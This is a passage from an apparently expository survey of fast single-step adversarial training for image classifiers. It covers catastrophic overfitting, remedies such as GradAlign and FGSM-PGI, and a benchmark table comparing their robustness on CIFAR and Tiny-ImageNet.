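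On small MNIST networks at an epsilon of 0.1, exact verification proved 96.8% of test digits safe after single-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. Gradient masking cannot produce such a proof, so the robustness was real.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The two results of 0.0% in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. The network becomes moderately robust, then loses nearly all its robustness to PGD within an epoch or so while continuing to resist FGSM. This differs from ordinary robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy declines gradually, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes.

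*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) reports a typical case on CIFAR-10, in which accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23 while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average PGD loss had never been more than 5% above the FGSM loss. Someone watching only FGSM accuracy would think training had suddenly succeeded. The warning sign is a growing gap between the two losses, which *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) also uses to show gradient masking.

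Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the network every few dozen batches to examine the collapse more closely. The main drop took 75 batches, about a fifth of an epoch. Over one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the training attack and PGD had begun to diverge 200 to 300 batches before the drop. Accuracy under a three-step attack with small steps rose to 86%, so a weak iterative attack can miss the collapse.

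Pan's explanation is that the collapse barely changes the training loss, so minimizing that loss does almost nothing to move the weights back. Moving in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but removed about 70% to 77% of the robustness. The measurements come from small networks, and Pan calls the accompanying mathematical argument informal.

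Other recent papers look for the cause in what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* attributes the collapse to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, with the network overfitting to the perturbation as if it were a trigger. This resembles the explanation of label leaking. These accounts could all be true, since one concerns the path of the weights and the others concern what the weights compute.

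### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop training when accuracy under attack collapses. Wong and colleagues check for this after each epoch by running a five-step PGD attack on one training batch. This preserved some robustness in FGSM training without a random start, but the model reached only 38.9% robust accuracy and 71.1% clean accuracy.

With a random start, single-step training still fails, but at a larger epsilon. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, the random start raised the largest workable epsilon from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again 0%. Wong and colleagues had suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by moving every PGD training example to a corner of the allowed box, which removes the variety, but robust accuracy stayed at about 50.5%.

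They argue instead that the random start shortens the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate. With a step of 1.25ε, the perturbation's L2 length is about the same as if every pixel had moved by 7/255 instead of 8/255. Plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.4% robust accuracy, against 45.6% with the random start and 36.4% with the full step. (All three used early stopping.)

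Their own remedy, GradAlign, addresses the curvature directly by penalizing differences in direction between the input gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point within epsilon. This keeps the loss closer to linear within epsilon, as FGSM assumes, but differentiating the penalty takes extra computation.

*SORA* (2026) sorts later remedies into groups, including more randomness, extra penalties, adaptive step sizes and better starting points. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) introduced an influential example of the last group, FGSM-PGI, which starts the attack from perturbations computed earlier in training.

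### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on these remedies have used different networks, training schedules and data, so their results are hard to compare. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, reimplemented more than twenty methods under common conditions. With each method, they trained a ResNet-18, or a close variant of it on Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet), for 100 epochs without extra data. They kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images. The table gives average accuracy under AutoAttack over three runs at an epsilon of 8/255, and the training time on CIFAR-10.

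| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.3% | 16.6% | 14.9% | 33 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.1% | 21.4% | 16.3% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 48.0% | 25.4% | 17.9% | 94 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.9% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 44 |
| LIET | 50.0% | 26.6% | 19.9% | 43 |
| NuAT | 50.1% | 14.4% | 10.2% | 49 |
| PGD | 44.3% | 21.4% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.5% | 26.9% | 19.8% | 117 |

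(LIET removes label information during training. NuAT penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images.)

Plain FGSM training scores above 0% here because the benchmark uses a checkpoint from before any collapse. Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they list PGD both with and without it, and the two results differ by six points on CIFAR-10. Single-step training looks better than it is when compared with PGD without averaging, so the last row, PGD with averaging, is the fair reference.

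The best single-step methods nearly match that row. LIET is half a point behind on CIFAR-10, a quarter of a point behind on CIFAR-100 and level on Tiny-ImageNet, in roughly 35% to 40% of the training time. Its clean accuracy is lower, however, with 50.5% of unaltered CIFAR-100 images classified correctly, compared with 57.6% for PGD with averaged weights. FGSM-PGI comes within about one point of PGD on both measures on CIFAR-100.

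AutoAttack was necessary to see this. Under 50-step PGD on CIFAR-10, LIET appears to be ahead of PGD training, with 56.0% against 54.2%.

Stability is a bigger difference. NuAT is the best single-step method in the table on CIFAR-10 and the worst on the other two datasets. Another method, ELLE, averaged 32.5% on CIFAR-10 with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points across three runs, so anyone using it would have to train several networks and discard the failed ones.

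Pan's November 2026 study addresses this problem by adding a safeguard to a single-step method that had collapsed in two of four runs on CIFAR-10. If validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best value, the safeguard replaces the weights with their running average. None of the four runs with the safeguard collapsed. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 50.45% on CIFAR-10, 27.15% on CIFAR-100 and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet. These results equal or slightly exceed those of PGD training with averaged weights, in about half the time. Pan tuned the method separately for each dataset and took the other methods' results from the benchmark, which may explain some of the lead on the two harder datasets.

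Raising the safeguard's threshold from eight points to ten let one run collapse to 7.9%. The safeguard also can't rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average deteriorates too. In one run without the safeguard, validation accuracy under PGD stayed at 59% while test accuracy under AutoAttack was below 8%. A network trained on single-step examples therefore needs testing with a strong attack on fresh test images before anyone relies on it, even if its training curves look normal.

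For small networks at an epsilon of 8/255, single-step training is now a reasonable substitute for PGD training. The evidence for larger perturbations is older and less favourable. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.2% robust accuracy for FGSM with a random start and early stopping, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training. The benchmark doesn't cover perturbations of that size or full-sized ImageNet images.
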